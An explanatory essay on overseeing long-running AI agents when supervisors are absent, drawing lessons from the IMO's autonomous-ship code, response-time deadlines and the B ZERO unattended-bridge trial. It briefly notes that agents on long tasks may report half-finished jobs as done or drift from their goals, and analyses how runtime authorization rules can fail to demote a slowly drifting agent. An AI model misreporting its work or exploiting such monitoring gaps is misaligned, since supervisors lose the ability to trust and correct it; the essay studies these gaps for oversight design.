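# Overseeing long-running AI agents when human contact is intermittent: lessons from autonomous ships

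## Ships supervised from shore and AI agents that run for days

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing an action, carrying it out with software tools and reading the result. In 2026 agents work for hours at a stretch with nobody watching, and teams of them on large mathematics projects have run for days or weeks. The supervisor is the person who is responsible for the run and can give orders, answer questions and take over. That person may be asleep, in a meeting or still reading what the agent produced yesterday.

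Shipping has an older version of this problem. For nearly a decade, engineers and regulators have worked on cargo ships that sail with few or no people aboard, supervised by someone on shore over a radio or satellite link that sometimes drops out. They had to define how much the ship may do alone, how quickly a human must be able to respond, and what happens when nobody responds. Some of these definitions apply well to AI agents, though others hardly apply.

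### Ships with a supervisor ashore

In its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (the MASS Code), the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, loosely defines a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) as a ship that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree". The preamble narrows this somewhat to ships with autonomous or remotely operated technology that supplements or replaces work the crew on board would otherwise do. Extra automation alone is not enough, so a crewed ship with a better autopilot presumably stays a conventional ship. But the Code applies function by function, so a ship whose engine room runs without engineers can fall under it even with officers on the bridge.

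A remote operations centre lets people operate some or all of a ship's functions from elsewhere. Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, describe such centres as a way to monitor ships, and in some situations to steer them, in harbours, coastal waters and inland waterways. The numbers are still small. The IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* records that Japan told the committee of trials with four vessels and two centres. Early discussion was about ships with no humans involved, but Kei (2026), writing in *MASS Momentum* as a vice president of the ship classification society ABS, sees the industry now aiming for a range of supervised and remotely supported operation. This shift makes the comparison with AI agents worth attempting, because we could learn little about supervision from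 ships that nobody supervises.

The Code still requires every ship to have a master, the person in command. The legal scholar Leite Neves da Luz points out in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that the master may now work from a remote operations centre, although if there are people on board, the master should be on board too. Several masters may take turns during one voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment.

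Almost everything a supervisor ashore knows about the ship arrives over the link. The ship sends its position, sensor data, alarms and the condition of its machinery, and it relays radio traffic with other vessels and ports. Commands go from shore to ship over the same link. Under the Code, remote operators should be able to see the state of the connection, which systems they can control and who is controlling them now. When capacity drops, the more important data should go first, in an order the operator has written down beforehand.

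Links at sea fail for ordinary reasons. Mobile networks on land reach only a limited way offshore. Beyond that, a ship depends on satellites, and geostationary satellites, which stay above the equator, serve high latitudes poorly. Heavy rain weakens the signal, the ship's own superstructure can block the antenna, and equipment breaks at either end. Even a working link can be slow or have little bandwidth. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to reach a geostationary satellite and come back down, so a command and its confirmation take at least half a second. A low-bandwidth link may carry alarms but no video. Under the Code, no single failure should reduce the link's capacity, and the operator should have measures ready for a disconnection, up to putting the ship into a fallback state that the designers defined in advance.

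Some delegations at the IMO thought this inadequate and asked for a proper analysis of network capacity. Research on the subject is also limited. Neurohr and colleagues cite a review of risk models for automated ships in which only two studies explicitly dealt with communication between the ship and its shore centre.

### The legal status of the MASS Code

In 2018 the IMO began working out how its existing rules could accommodate autonomous ships, and in 2019 it issued interim guidelines for trials. Its Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code at its 111th session in May 2026, and the Code took effect on 1 July.

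The Code is not yet mandatory, and the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) presents this as a chance for member states to test it before it becomes compulsory. It covers cargo ships under the main safety treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) puts the size limit at 500 gross tonnage or more, though the IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller cargo ships where practicable. The Code excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships and government ships on non-commercial service. Even for a ship within its scope, it applies only where the national authority finds the other rules impracticable or insufficient. The Code does not settle who pays after an accident, as Leite Neves da Luz notes, but the way it is used in practice may shape what authorities and companies come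 to regard as reasonable.

The IMO plans to develop a binding version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested bringing it into force in 2036. The committee kept 2030 as its target for adoption but may reconsider it.

In between, there will be a trial period, the "experience-building phase", in which governments are to submit data on how the Code works in practice. The committee agreed in May to hold one, but its working group ran out of time to discuss what the phase should look like and left that to the next session, MSC 112. The IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) gives the dates as 14 to 18 December 2026, so in early December the phase still has no agreed design. The U.S. Coast Guard expects the session to finish the framework. Leite Neves da Luz wants the phase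 to cover degraded connectivity, competing alerts from several ships and attempted overrides under time pressure, arguing that near misses and failed interventions reveal more than a count of voyages without casualties. For now, anyone who borrows from the Code is relying on rules that have been in use for only five months, with no agreed way of recording how they have worked.

### AI agents and the length of their runs

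The IMO uses "agent" for any human or software that performs or supervises control actions, which is broader than "AI agent". *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, divides an AI agent into the model that picks the next action and the harness, the surrounding software that runs the tools, stores notes and retries after errors. It finds that the harness often limits how long a task the system can finish. On long tasks, an agent can also lose track of an earlier decision, report a half-finished job as done, or drift from the goal its user gave it. Unlike a failed engine, which sets off an alarm, an agent that has drifted may keep producing files at the usual rate.

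By June 2026, AI agents had reportedly worked alone for nine to fourteen hours, which is longer than a night's sleep. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor with early access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable, reported on 9 June that it would work for up to a dozen hours on specifications several pages long (*What it feels like to work with Mythos*, 2026). Three weeks later, he described Fable working alone for nine hours on software projects that would have taken a team well over a week (*The twilight of the chatbots*, 2026). The same essay mentions a test by the research group Epoch AI in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, worked alone for 14 hours, at a cost of $251, and built a software package that would take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. These reports cover one enthusiastic tester's projects and one experiment, and the dozen hours is a maximum, so they show what was possible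 in June but not how long a typical run lasts.

A better-known figure sounds like a run length and isn't one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" for each leading model, and the definition in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* concerns the difficulty of tasks. METR has skilled people do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take (for some tasks it has to rely on estimates). It then gives the same tasks to an agent and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. In its usual form, with *t* for the human time, the curve is

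P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon lies at *h* × 4^(−1/β), which is always shorter; if β were 1, a 12-hour horizon at 50% would shrink to 3 hours at 80%.

"Half the time" is an average across tasks, and the odds can differ from one task to the next. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

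Recent estimates of AI agents' time horizons are high but uncertain. In March, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could already do nearly every task in the test set. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It has since moved to harder tests, and on 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite has tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, and the models are weaker where the work calls for judgment.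 When METR had the models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

There are other reasons to read the figure with care. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes difficulty hardly rises at all, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. The kind of work matters even more. In a January note METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times below those for software. And Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success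 the extrapolations came out 33 and 41 times too long. (That is a case against the extrapolations. METR's measurements on its own tasks could be perfectly sound.)

METR says the horizon is not the time an agent can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person 12 hours might take an agent an afternoon or less. The gap was wider in Epoch's test. At 40 hours a week, 2 to 17 weeks of human work is 80 to 680 hours, or roughly 6 to 49 hours for every hour of the run. A supervisor needs to know both the run length, which is how long nobody may be watching, and the human time, which gives a rough idea of how much there is to check afterwards.

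### Three ways oversight goes missing

Contact between a supervisor and a machine can fail in three ways. The link can be down, so a supervisor who is at the desk and ready to act cannot reach the machine. The supervisor can be away, so nobody reads a question that arrives at three in the morning, even though the link works. Or the supervisor can be at the desk with a working link but have more output than one person can read.

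Ships mostly lose contact because the link fails. A remote operations centre can keep someone on watch around the clock, but bad weather can still interrupt the signal. Agents tend to run in data centres or on office machines with good connections. If an agent loses its connection to the model, it often stops, because the model chooses its actions, whereas a ship that loses its link keeps moving. The main problems with agents are that nobody watches most runs overnight and that there is too much work to review afterwards. Mollick reports that a quarter of OpenAI's workers have at least four agents running at once every week. If each agent did only a few days' worth of human work overnight, no one could review it all properly the next morning.

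The division isn't strict, because a centre that looks after several ships can fall behind too. Leite Neves da Luz calls this general kind of failure a "capability gap", in which someone is responsible but lacks the information, time, authority or means to act, and regards it as the more precise risk in the Code. It is also the easiest of the three failures to miss. A lost connection shows up on a monitor and an absent supervisor is obvious, but a supervisor who approves requests without reading the work appears to be doing the job, even to someone who checks.

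The remedies also differ. A second satellite terminal doesn't help if the supervisor is asleep, and a night shift doesn't help if the supervisor is two weeks behind on reviews. So before a ship leaves port or an agent starts its run, somebody has to decide how much it may do on its own, how often it must check in, and how it should stop if an answer comes too late or not at all.

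## What levels of autonomy measure

People usually describe how much a machine is allowed to do alone by giving it a level on a numbered scale. These scales aren't interchangeable, even though most start with a human who does everything and end with a machine that needs nobody. One ranks machines by who makes the decisions and another partly by where the crew is, so a 3 on the first may have nothing to do with a 3 on the second.

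### What the scales rank

Many of these scales derive from one that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's AI agents by risk, still traces graded automation back to it. The scale's ten levels describe stages in making a decision. According to Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, the human is effectively in control up to level 6, even if only a veto over the machine's proposals remains, and the automation is in control from level 7. The step from level 6 to level 7 therefore matters much more than the others.

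The IMO's four degrees of autonomy come from the review of existing rules that it began in 2018. Crossley (2026) explains them to a ship insurer's customers in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*. At degree 1, the ship has automated processes and decision support, and seafarers on board operate it and stand ready to take control. A degree 2 ship is remotely controlled with seafarers on board, a degree 3 ship is remotely controlled without them, and a degree 4 ship decides and acts by itself. The degrees rank both how much the automation does and where the people are. If a degree 3 ship takes on a crew, it becomes a degree 2 ship, even though its machines are the same.

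The IMO meant the degrees only for that review. Since then they have appeared on declaration forms that require owners of ordinary ships to state a "degree of autonomy". The right answer for such a ship is "Not applicable", but Crossley reports that the question confuses owners because degree 1, read by itself, describes automation that is already standard across the world's fleet.

Classification societies, which set technical standards for ships and inspect them, have their own scales. Lloyd's Register ranks the relation between operator and automation on seven levels, AL0 to AL6. These run from decision support, to automation that an operator watches and can step in to control, to automatic control with no intervention. DNV has five levels and applies them only to navigation. Both use their levels to set system requirements as automation increases.

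*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks levels of autonomy by the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. In its example, a user asks an agent for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model and tools stay the same at every level, and only the user's part changes.

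| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request, for example with search queries | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the plan and takes over any part of the work |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks for preferences and expertise | Comments, pauses the run and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
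| 4 | Approver | Asks only about obstacles and consequential actions | Supplies passwords, approves or refuses |
| 5 | Observer | Never asks | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A brilliant agent that has to consult its user before every action has low autonomy. An agent that can use only a calculator has high autonomy if it runs in the background unsupervised. But the test they propose muddies this distinction. The agent first tries a set of tasks alone, and testers add more help in each round until it reaches a chosen success rate. The help it needed then determines its level. That must depend heavily on how capable the agent is and how hard the tasks are. (They have company: the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) finds that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.)

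The levels also tie how often an agent asks for help to how far its user can intervene. The scale therefore has no obvious place for an agent that works all night without asking a question but whose supervisor can take over at any moment, which is an ordinary arrangement for an overnight run. Such an agent asks as little as a level 5 agent but is as easy to take over as a level 2 agent.

### Whether autonomy comes in levels at all

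Rødseth and Wennersberg think grading autonomy is a mistake. They base their argument on the vocabulary for autonomous ships that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2022. It defines a process as automatic if it can function without human control under specified conditions, and as autonomous if, under certain conditions, it is "designed and verified to be controlled by automation, without human assistance".

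1. The automation does the same thing in both cases. A process is autonomous when people can trust the automation to control it without supervision.
2. That trust holds only under certain conditions, so the same machine can be autonomous in one situation and merely automatic in another.
3. Only one party is in control at a time. Either the operator has to pay attention or the operator is free to do something else.
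4. For a given process under given conditions, autonomy is therefore either present or absent.
5. A ship has many processes, such as navigation, energy production and fire protection, each with its own conditions. A single number for the whole ship hides which of them need a person, and when.

They illustrate this with an autopilot. It is autonomous when there are no obstacles ahead and the operator knows that no collision is possible for a sufficient time. In waters with obstacles it is only automatic, because the operator must keep judging whether the situation is still safe and take control if it isn't. If the crew connects it to an anti-collision radar that gives the operator enough warning of danger, it is autonomous in those waters too, until the alarm sounds. The radar does not make it steer any better. For AI agents, this suggests that a reliable alarm could sometimes help unattended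 work more than a better model would.

On this view, scales like Sheridan and Verplank's mostly measure how a person exercises control while still responsible for it. The ISO vocabulary calls the ways of doing so "operator control modes" and lists four: monitoring, strategic control, tactical control and direct control. The crew's location affects only how long a person needs to respond, not the degree of autonomy.

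Rødseth and Wennersberg also doubt that ships will reach "full autonomy", the top level of most scales. Owners will want to give a ship new instructions during a voyage, and the law will require a captain somewhere. Once a company is paying for a remote operations centre, it is also usually cheaper to leave the hardest situations to its staff than to automate them. Much of this applies to agents, whose users also change their minds halfway through a task.

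The argument is weakest where it moves from trust to a yes-or-no answer about autonomy. Evidence of reliability comes in degrees. A radar that misses one vessel in a million deserves more trust than one that misses one in a thousand, but someone has to decide how reliable is good enough. Autonomy in this sense is therefore a judgment people make about a machine. That may be enough for the argument, since a supervisor deciding whether to go to sleep also needs a yes or no.

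Autopilots also differ in the range of conditions in which they can safely be left alone. If one is safe to leave alone wherever another is, and in fog as well, it seems fair to call it more autonomous. But if one copes with fog and the other with heavy traffic, ranking them requires deciding how much fog matters compared with traffic.

Rødseth has taken both positions. *Levels of autonomy for ships* (Rødseth et al., 2022) combined the degree of automation and the degree of human control in a matrix, and turned it into a set of practical levels based on how a company would probably organise its crew. The 2023 paper concedes that its definitions may not seem fundamentally new, but argues that they make the requirements clearer.

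Defenders of scales can reply that regulators need something to attach duties to and buyers need a short label to compare products. Several proposals for agents use levels to set requirements. The TrustX framework adopts the five user roles of Feng and colleagues and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, lists the evidence an agent needs for each level. An agent that only suggests code needs none, while one that merges and deploys code unattended needs, among other things, a signed record of origin for everything it produces. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) ranks the accountability an organisation is willing to assume and recommends that an agent not operate above that level.

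Duties can attach to single functions just as well as to a whole system, as DNV's navigation levels show. A stronger argument for one overall level is that it makes products easier to compare, because few buyers want to read a page of conditions for each. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its tools and environment. This maximum has a clear meaning even when an agent's functions differ in autonomy. But it is imprecise, since an agent that can only read files unsupervised could hold the same certificate as one that can spend money unsupervised.

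### Modes of operation in the MASS Code

In 2021 the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee envisaged a code "suitable for all four degrees of autonomy", but the Code it adopted five years later defines no numbered degrees. The IMO calls processes and equipment "autonomous" if they are "designed and verified to, under specified conditions, determine control action(s) without human intervention". A control action can be acquiring or analysing information, or making or carrying out a decision. On a literal reading of this definition, a system that identifies nearby vessels by itself could count as autonomous even while a person steers.

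A ship has "modes of operation" rather than a degree of autonomy. A mode describes whether the ship's functions are autonomous or remotely operated, and whether people are on board. The mode may change between phases of a voyage, so a ship could be under remote control in harbour and navigate autonomously in open water. The ship's documents should set out the procedure and criteria for each change. They should also identify which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, which human or software performs each one, who or what supervises it, and where those people and software are located. A summary of how the tasks are divided accompanies the ship's safety certificate.

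Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction in the draft code, which was used because the final text was not yet public. The draft defined autonomous ships by equipment that needs no human assistance or interaction, but it also required human oversight and control. That requirement and the draft's rules on minimum staffing make it questionable whether any function can be completely autonomous in practice.

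The final text keeps the requirement. According to paragraph 8.7.2, operating a ship without any human interaction "has limitations", so the crew and remote operators should "always" be ready to step in for an autonomous function, and stepping in should not endanger the task. In Friedman's view, the paragraph acknowledges the contradiction without elaborating.

The definition's phrase "under specified conditions" removes most of the contradiction. A function may need nobody while those conditions hold but need someone when they end, like the autopilot with the radar. The word "always" is harder to reconcile, because if operators must be ready at every second, they have to keep watching, and the function is only automatic in the ISO sense. Paragraph 8.7.4 supports a less strict reading, since it gives operators "ample time" and sufficient information to take charge. On that reading, how autonomous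 a function can be depends on how much time counts as ample.

Friedman also asks whether a remote operations centre could run without humans. The final Code defines a remote operator as a qualified person, and every ship has a human master. But software may supervise a function, provided the description of the mode includes this. By analogy, a company could use one AI model to monitor another and still keep the human supervisor.

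### One agent with four functions

Suppose an agent maintains a small company's software and can read files, edit code, send email and spend money. The agent's supervisor could borrow from the Code by giving each function its own mode and changing some of the modes at night, much as a ship changes mode when it leaves harbour.

| Function | While the supervisor is at work | Overnight |
|---|---|---|
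| Reading files | Autonomous within the project's folders | No change |
| Editing code | Autonomous on a separate copy; the supervisor approves changes to the live product | Autonomous on the copy; changes to the live product wait |
| Sending email | The agent drafts and the supervisor approves each message | Drafts only |
| Spending money | The supervisor approves each purchase | Autonomous up to a small limit for computing costs; everything else waits |

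Reading files would be close to level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, and sending email would be at level 4. A supervisor couldn't tell from an average of the four functions how much autonomy the agent has over money.

Other papers have reached similar arrangements without drawing on ships. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) sets trust separately for each skill, at one of four levels. The agent drafts without executing, acts after approval, acts while a human checks a sample, or acts freely with an audit afterwards. On the same call, a sales agent can judge by itself whether a potential customer is worth pursuing but only draft contract terms. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse, and permissions that adapt to the risk where the stakes are high.

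A table like this can make the functions look more independent than they are. An agent that reads a confidential file does little harm unless it can also send email. Under the Code, anyone who assesses the risk of one function should also consider the consequences for the others. Agents need that check even more than ships do, because a ship's engine control and fire detection are usually separate systems, whereas one model chooses all of an agent's actions. A single misunderstanding of the instructions may lead the agent to edit the wrong code, write to the wrong customer and buy the wrong thing in the same night.

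### Changing the mode during a run

Some designs change an agent's authority according to how its work is going. Early research on "adjustable autonomy" let the agent choose when to hand over a decision. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) assumes that the agent has no guarantee of when a reply will come or how good it will be. An agent whose supervisor is asleep is in the same position. The agent could respond by changing the arrangements for the decision, such as its timing. Newer designs tend to let people or a separate program control the agent's authority.

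Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, make authority something an agent earns skill by skill, starting with observation and moving through isolated drafts and approved outputs to independent work. For a promotion, the share of outputs that humans corrected must be below a threshold and lower than three review periods earlier. If an automatic quality scorer is available, enough outputs must also pass it, and a human must then authorise the promotion. Demotion is automatic when corrections or uncertainty rise too far. (Taken literally, the formula never promotes an agent that needs no corrections from the start, because zero cannot fall.)

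A low correction rate can also mean that the reviewer has stopped reading carefully. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this and recommend regular checks on reviewers. Their pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition and an AI judge. When requests moved to a new topic, the average quality score fell from 0.957 to 0.930, and a different way of generating answers brought it back to 0.957. The pilot showed some ability to repair answers, but it didn't test whether the promotions and demotions improve safety.

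*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) accepts that good performance may widen an agent's authority below a fixed ceiling, but objects to letting performance raise the ceiling. Evidence from the agent's own session can't support a claim about security without something external, such as an independent audit. For the agent above, a good month of purchases might justify fewer approvals, but someone else should set the spending limit. The paper also raises the question of whether an old authorisation still holds after the model, its memory or the surrounding software changes. The Code addresses this for ships by calling for an additional survey after major software changes to autonomous functions.

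The most informative test comes from Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*. Their rule calculates a readiness score from estimates of trust *T*, stability *S* and risk *R*, each between 0 and 1:

*g* = 0.5*T* + 0.3*S* − 0.2*R*

The score corresponds to one of six levels of authority, with boundaries at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. If the score drops by more than 0.10 in one step, authority immediately falls to the level that the new score supports. Authority rises by one level only after the score has been at least 0.05 above the current level's upper boundary for three steps in a row.

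Shihab and colleagues tested the rule on 100 simulated histories, each with 20 steps of degraded conditions. When conditions worsened suddenly, the rule cut authority at once and left it too high for an average of 0.8 of the 20 steps. A comparison rule that needed three readings to raise or lower authority left it too high for about 10. But when the same decline took 5 to 20 steps, the first rule left authority too high for 16 to 19 steps, while the comparison rule stayed at about 10.

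Suppose the score starts at 0.70, which supports level 4, and loses 0.03 at each of ten steps. It ends at 0.40, which supports only level 2, but the agent keeps level 4 because no single drop exceeds 0.10. This is a serious gap for long runs, because an agent that slowly drifts from its goal may never produce a sudden drop. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger for a low score, but they haven't tested one. All the signals were synthetic and the levels carried no actual permissions, so the results are weak evidence of how often a real agent would keep a level its score no longer supported. But the flaw comes from the rule, so it would also exist with real signals.

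*Managed Autonomy at Runtime* (Ramaswamy and Wang, 2026) separates an agent's permission to act from the way the system governs it. Five "execution gears" control the agent's actions, and four governance states sit above them. In 10,000 simulated episodes of three robot arms doing an assembly task, with fault sizes based on measurements of real arms, the system detected 99.6% of anomalies, against 2.1% for a single-agent baseline, and did so 3.5 times faster. Anomalies are much harder to define in an agent's email or code, where no sensor measures how far the work is from what was intended.

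Of these designs, Weber and Taneja's best suits an absent supervisor, because it lowers an agent's authority automatically but raises it only with a human's approval. Shihab and colleagues let authority rise again automatically. On average, more than half of the increases after conditions began to recover came while the trust score was still below 0.60, a threshold they had chosen for the evaluation. Requiring approval also has a drawback, because an agent that loses a permission overnight to a false alarm has to work without it until somebody wakes up.

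## How long a supervisor can be away

A supervisor can sleep while a machine works only if the machine can manage alone for as long as the supervisor needs to get back in charge. *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) defines these two times for ships. The maximum response time, T_MR, is the longest an operator needs to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. The response deadline, T_DL, is the shortest time for which the automation can keep a process safe by itself. Both depend on the circumstances, so a ship's deadline may be different in fog than in clear weather.

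### Two times and one rule

Both figures are worst cases, and the rule follows from that. Suppose the automation raises an alarm. The operator may not be ready until T_MR has passed, and nobody can rely on the automation once T_DL has passed. If T_MR is the longer of the two, there may be a gap in which nobody is in control. An operator can therefore be away only while

T_DL > T_MR

An officer has the time between being ready and the deadline to deal with the problem. Rødseth and Wennersberg call being ready before the deadline a necessary condition. It clearly isn't sufficient, since an officer who is ready ten seconds before the deadline meets this condition but has only ten seconds to act.

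T_MR is measured from the alarm, so it isn't the same as the length of the absence. An officer can stay off the bridge all night if an alarm will always bring them back in time. But if nothing can wake the officer, T_MR lasts until the end of the night.

To find T_DL, Fjørtoft and Rødseth (2020), in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, describe how a ship could pass from normal sailing, through one or more worsening states, to a fallback such as a full stop. Each state has a minimum duration. There may be several such paths, and the deadline is the total for the quickest one:

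T_DL = the minimum, over all paths, of (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + …)

Suppose traffic would take at least 10 minutes to become difficult and another 8 to become unmanageable, while for a fog bank the times would be 5 and 4 minutes. The operator then has 9 minutes. Rødseth and colleagues apply the same logic to a ship's functions. If navigation is safe for 40 minutes and the engine for 15, the ship's deadline is 15 minutes.

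The calculation fails when nobody knows in advance whether the automation can resolve a situation without a human. According to Fjørtoft and Rødseth, designers can either give the automation a fixed time to try before it has to call someone, or assign the situation to the operator from the start. Once no such situations remain, every state has a known deadline, and the ship has "constrained autonomy", meaning that it operates alone only where it can warn the operator early enough. The drawback is that an operator has to handle some situations that the automation would have managed.

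Rødseth and colleagues divide automation and human control into four degrees each:

| Degree | Automation | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low: T_DL is zero | None: T_MR is infinite |
| 1 | Partial: T_DL is above zero, but the automation cannot calculate it | Available: T_MR is above about 20 minutes |
| 2 | Constrained: the automation can calculate T_DL | Discontinuous: T_MR is above about 1 minute |
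| 3 | Full: T_DL is infinite | Continuous: T_MR is about zero |

The one-minute figure is for crew who are awake but busy with something else, and the 20-minute figure is for crew who have to get out of bed and go to the controls. Both are rough. A year earlier, Fjørtoft and Rødseth had suggested less than 10 minutes for an operator who might be asleep.

Rødseth and Wennersberg reduce the combinations to three modes of cooperation. In the "operator exclusive" mode, the automation cannot handle the conditions, so T_DL is zero and the operator must be able to act immediately. In the "operator assisted" mode, the automation can cope for a while but cannot determine how long. The operator may step away briefly, but has to judge how long is safe. In the "constrained autonomous" mode, T_DL is known and exceeds T_MR, so the operator can do other things until the alarm sounds.

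By this scheme, many overnight agent runs are "operator assisted" at best. The agent may well work safely until morning, but nobody has calculated a deadline, and the supervisor has only judged that eight hours away will be fine. *Defining Ship Autonomy by Characteristic Factors* (Rødseth, 2018) gives an example of this kind of judgement, in which an operator leaves the controls for several minutes during an automated fjord crossing in good weather and light traffic.

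### How quickly people take over a ship

The evidence on T_MR at sea is limited. Rødseth and Wennersberg think it very likely that an operator in a remote operations centre could take over in less than a minute. They base this on driving experiments in which seven seconds seemed enough to take control of a car. They also assume that each operator looks after at most six ships and can pass difficult incidents to colleagues in a back office.

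Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, asks whether an operator needs "six seconds or six minutes" to take over, and finds that it depends on what the operator was doing. An operator who has been following the situation may need only seconds, but one who monitors several ships and has been busy with another is more likely to need minutes. Porathe therefore proposes "operator readiness levels", so that the automation can allow enough time for the operator on duty.

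Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, surveyed 47 master mariners, who are qualified to command a ship. When a junior officer on an ordinary ship calls the captain to the bridge, the captain has to work out quickly what is wrong, much like a supervisor after an alarm. On average, the respondents said they needed 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances. The longest answers, 10 and 30 minutes, matter more here than the averages because T_MR is a maximum. More experienced captains did not report being faster.

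The survey also covered the most stressful call each captain could remember. On average, captains took 3.1 minutes to take over and had 8.1 minutes available, compared with 10.3 in the most recent emergency. So the average captain had five minutes to spare, but one who needed ten minutes would have been too late.

These are recollections from a small sample, and only 37 people answered every question. The captains also had to walk to the bridge, whereas a shore operator probably sits next to the controls. But the captains had a colleague who could explain the situation. In the most stressful calls, 27 of 37 found the officer's handover effective, while only 18 found the bridge's automatic messages and alarms effective and 11 found them ineffective. An operator who takes over from automation has only automatic messages and alarms, so that takeover may take longer than those in the survey.

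### Eight hours without a watch

According to Fraunhofer CML's *Ship without a helmsman* (2023), the partners in the German project B ZERO spent almost four years developing a system that can navigate a ship for up to eight hours with nobody keeping watch on the bridge. They tested it on a real ship and presented the results in September 2023. The crew stays on board, and the system calls an officer when the situation is unclear or the watch-free period ends. The shipping group Bernhard Schulte Shipmanagement, one of the partners, explains in *Bernhard Schulte participates in the research and development project B ZERO* that the system is for the open sea with little traffic, although crews most need relief where traffic is dense.

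The bridge may stay empty for at most eight hours. This limit isn't T_MR, because the officer must be able to return within minutes. *Learning to Swim* (Ugé and Hochgeschurz, 2021) lists 15 preliminary limits at which the system calls for help. Some calls require the officer to take over. In others, the system requests an evaluation, after which the officer can choose one of its proposed manoeuvres and leave it in control.

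Several of the limits give the officer advance notice. The system calls the officer 12 minutes before the ship enters waters that the voyage plan reserves for humans, such as shallows or areas where the planners expect bad weather. It also calls if another vessel is due to pass within 1.5 nautical miles, with 12 minutes' notice if its own ship has to give way and 15 if the other vessel does. The time available to act is shorter, because the ship has to turn well before the two are closest. Other limits give no notice. The officer must take over immediately if the wind reaches force 8, or if the radar, the steering gear or another essential system fails, and the design includes no calculated deadline for these cases.

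The limits came from a literature search, a questionnaire that six project partners completed, and two workshops, so they rest on expert judgement. Twelve minutes is longer than any emergency response in the survey by Wróbel and colleagues, but shorter than the 20 minutes that Rødseth and colleagues allow for a sleeping crew. B ZERO seems better suited to an officer doing paperwork nearby than to one in bed.

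Yildiz, Constapel and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Risk Assessment of a Periodically Unattended Bridge*, estimated how often B ZERO would fail. They used fault trees, which combine the failure probabilities of individual parts. Among the project's own systems, the officer's takeover was the most likely to fail, at 4.8%. Across two sets of scenarios, one starting with a blackout and the other with machinery failure, the estimated chance of a collision was still about 40% lower than with an officer on the bridge. This is because an accident usually requires both the system and the officer to fail.

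In the blackout scenarios alone, however, a collision was about three times as likely as on a conventional bridge. A blackout disables both the automation and the alarm that should call the officer, so the crew doesn't hear in time about a vessel on a collision course. Many of the probabilities came from older literature or expert opinion, so the absolute figures deserve little weight. The blackout result is more convincing because it follows from the system's design.

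### Whether agents notice that they need help

This kind of bounded absence works only if the automation can predict when it will reach its limits, the supervisor's response time has an upper bound, and the alert reaches the supervisor.

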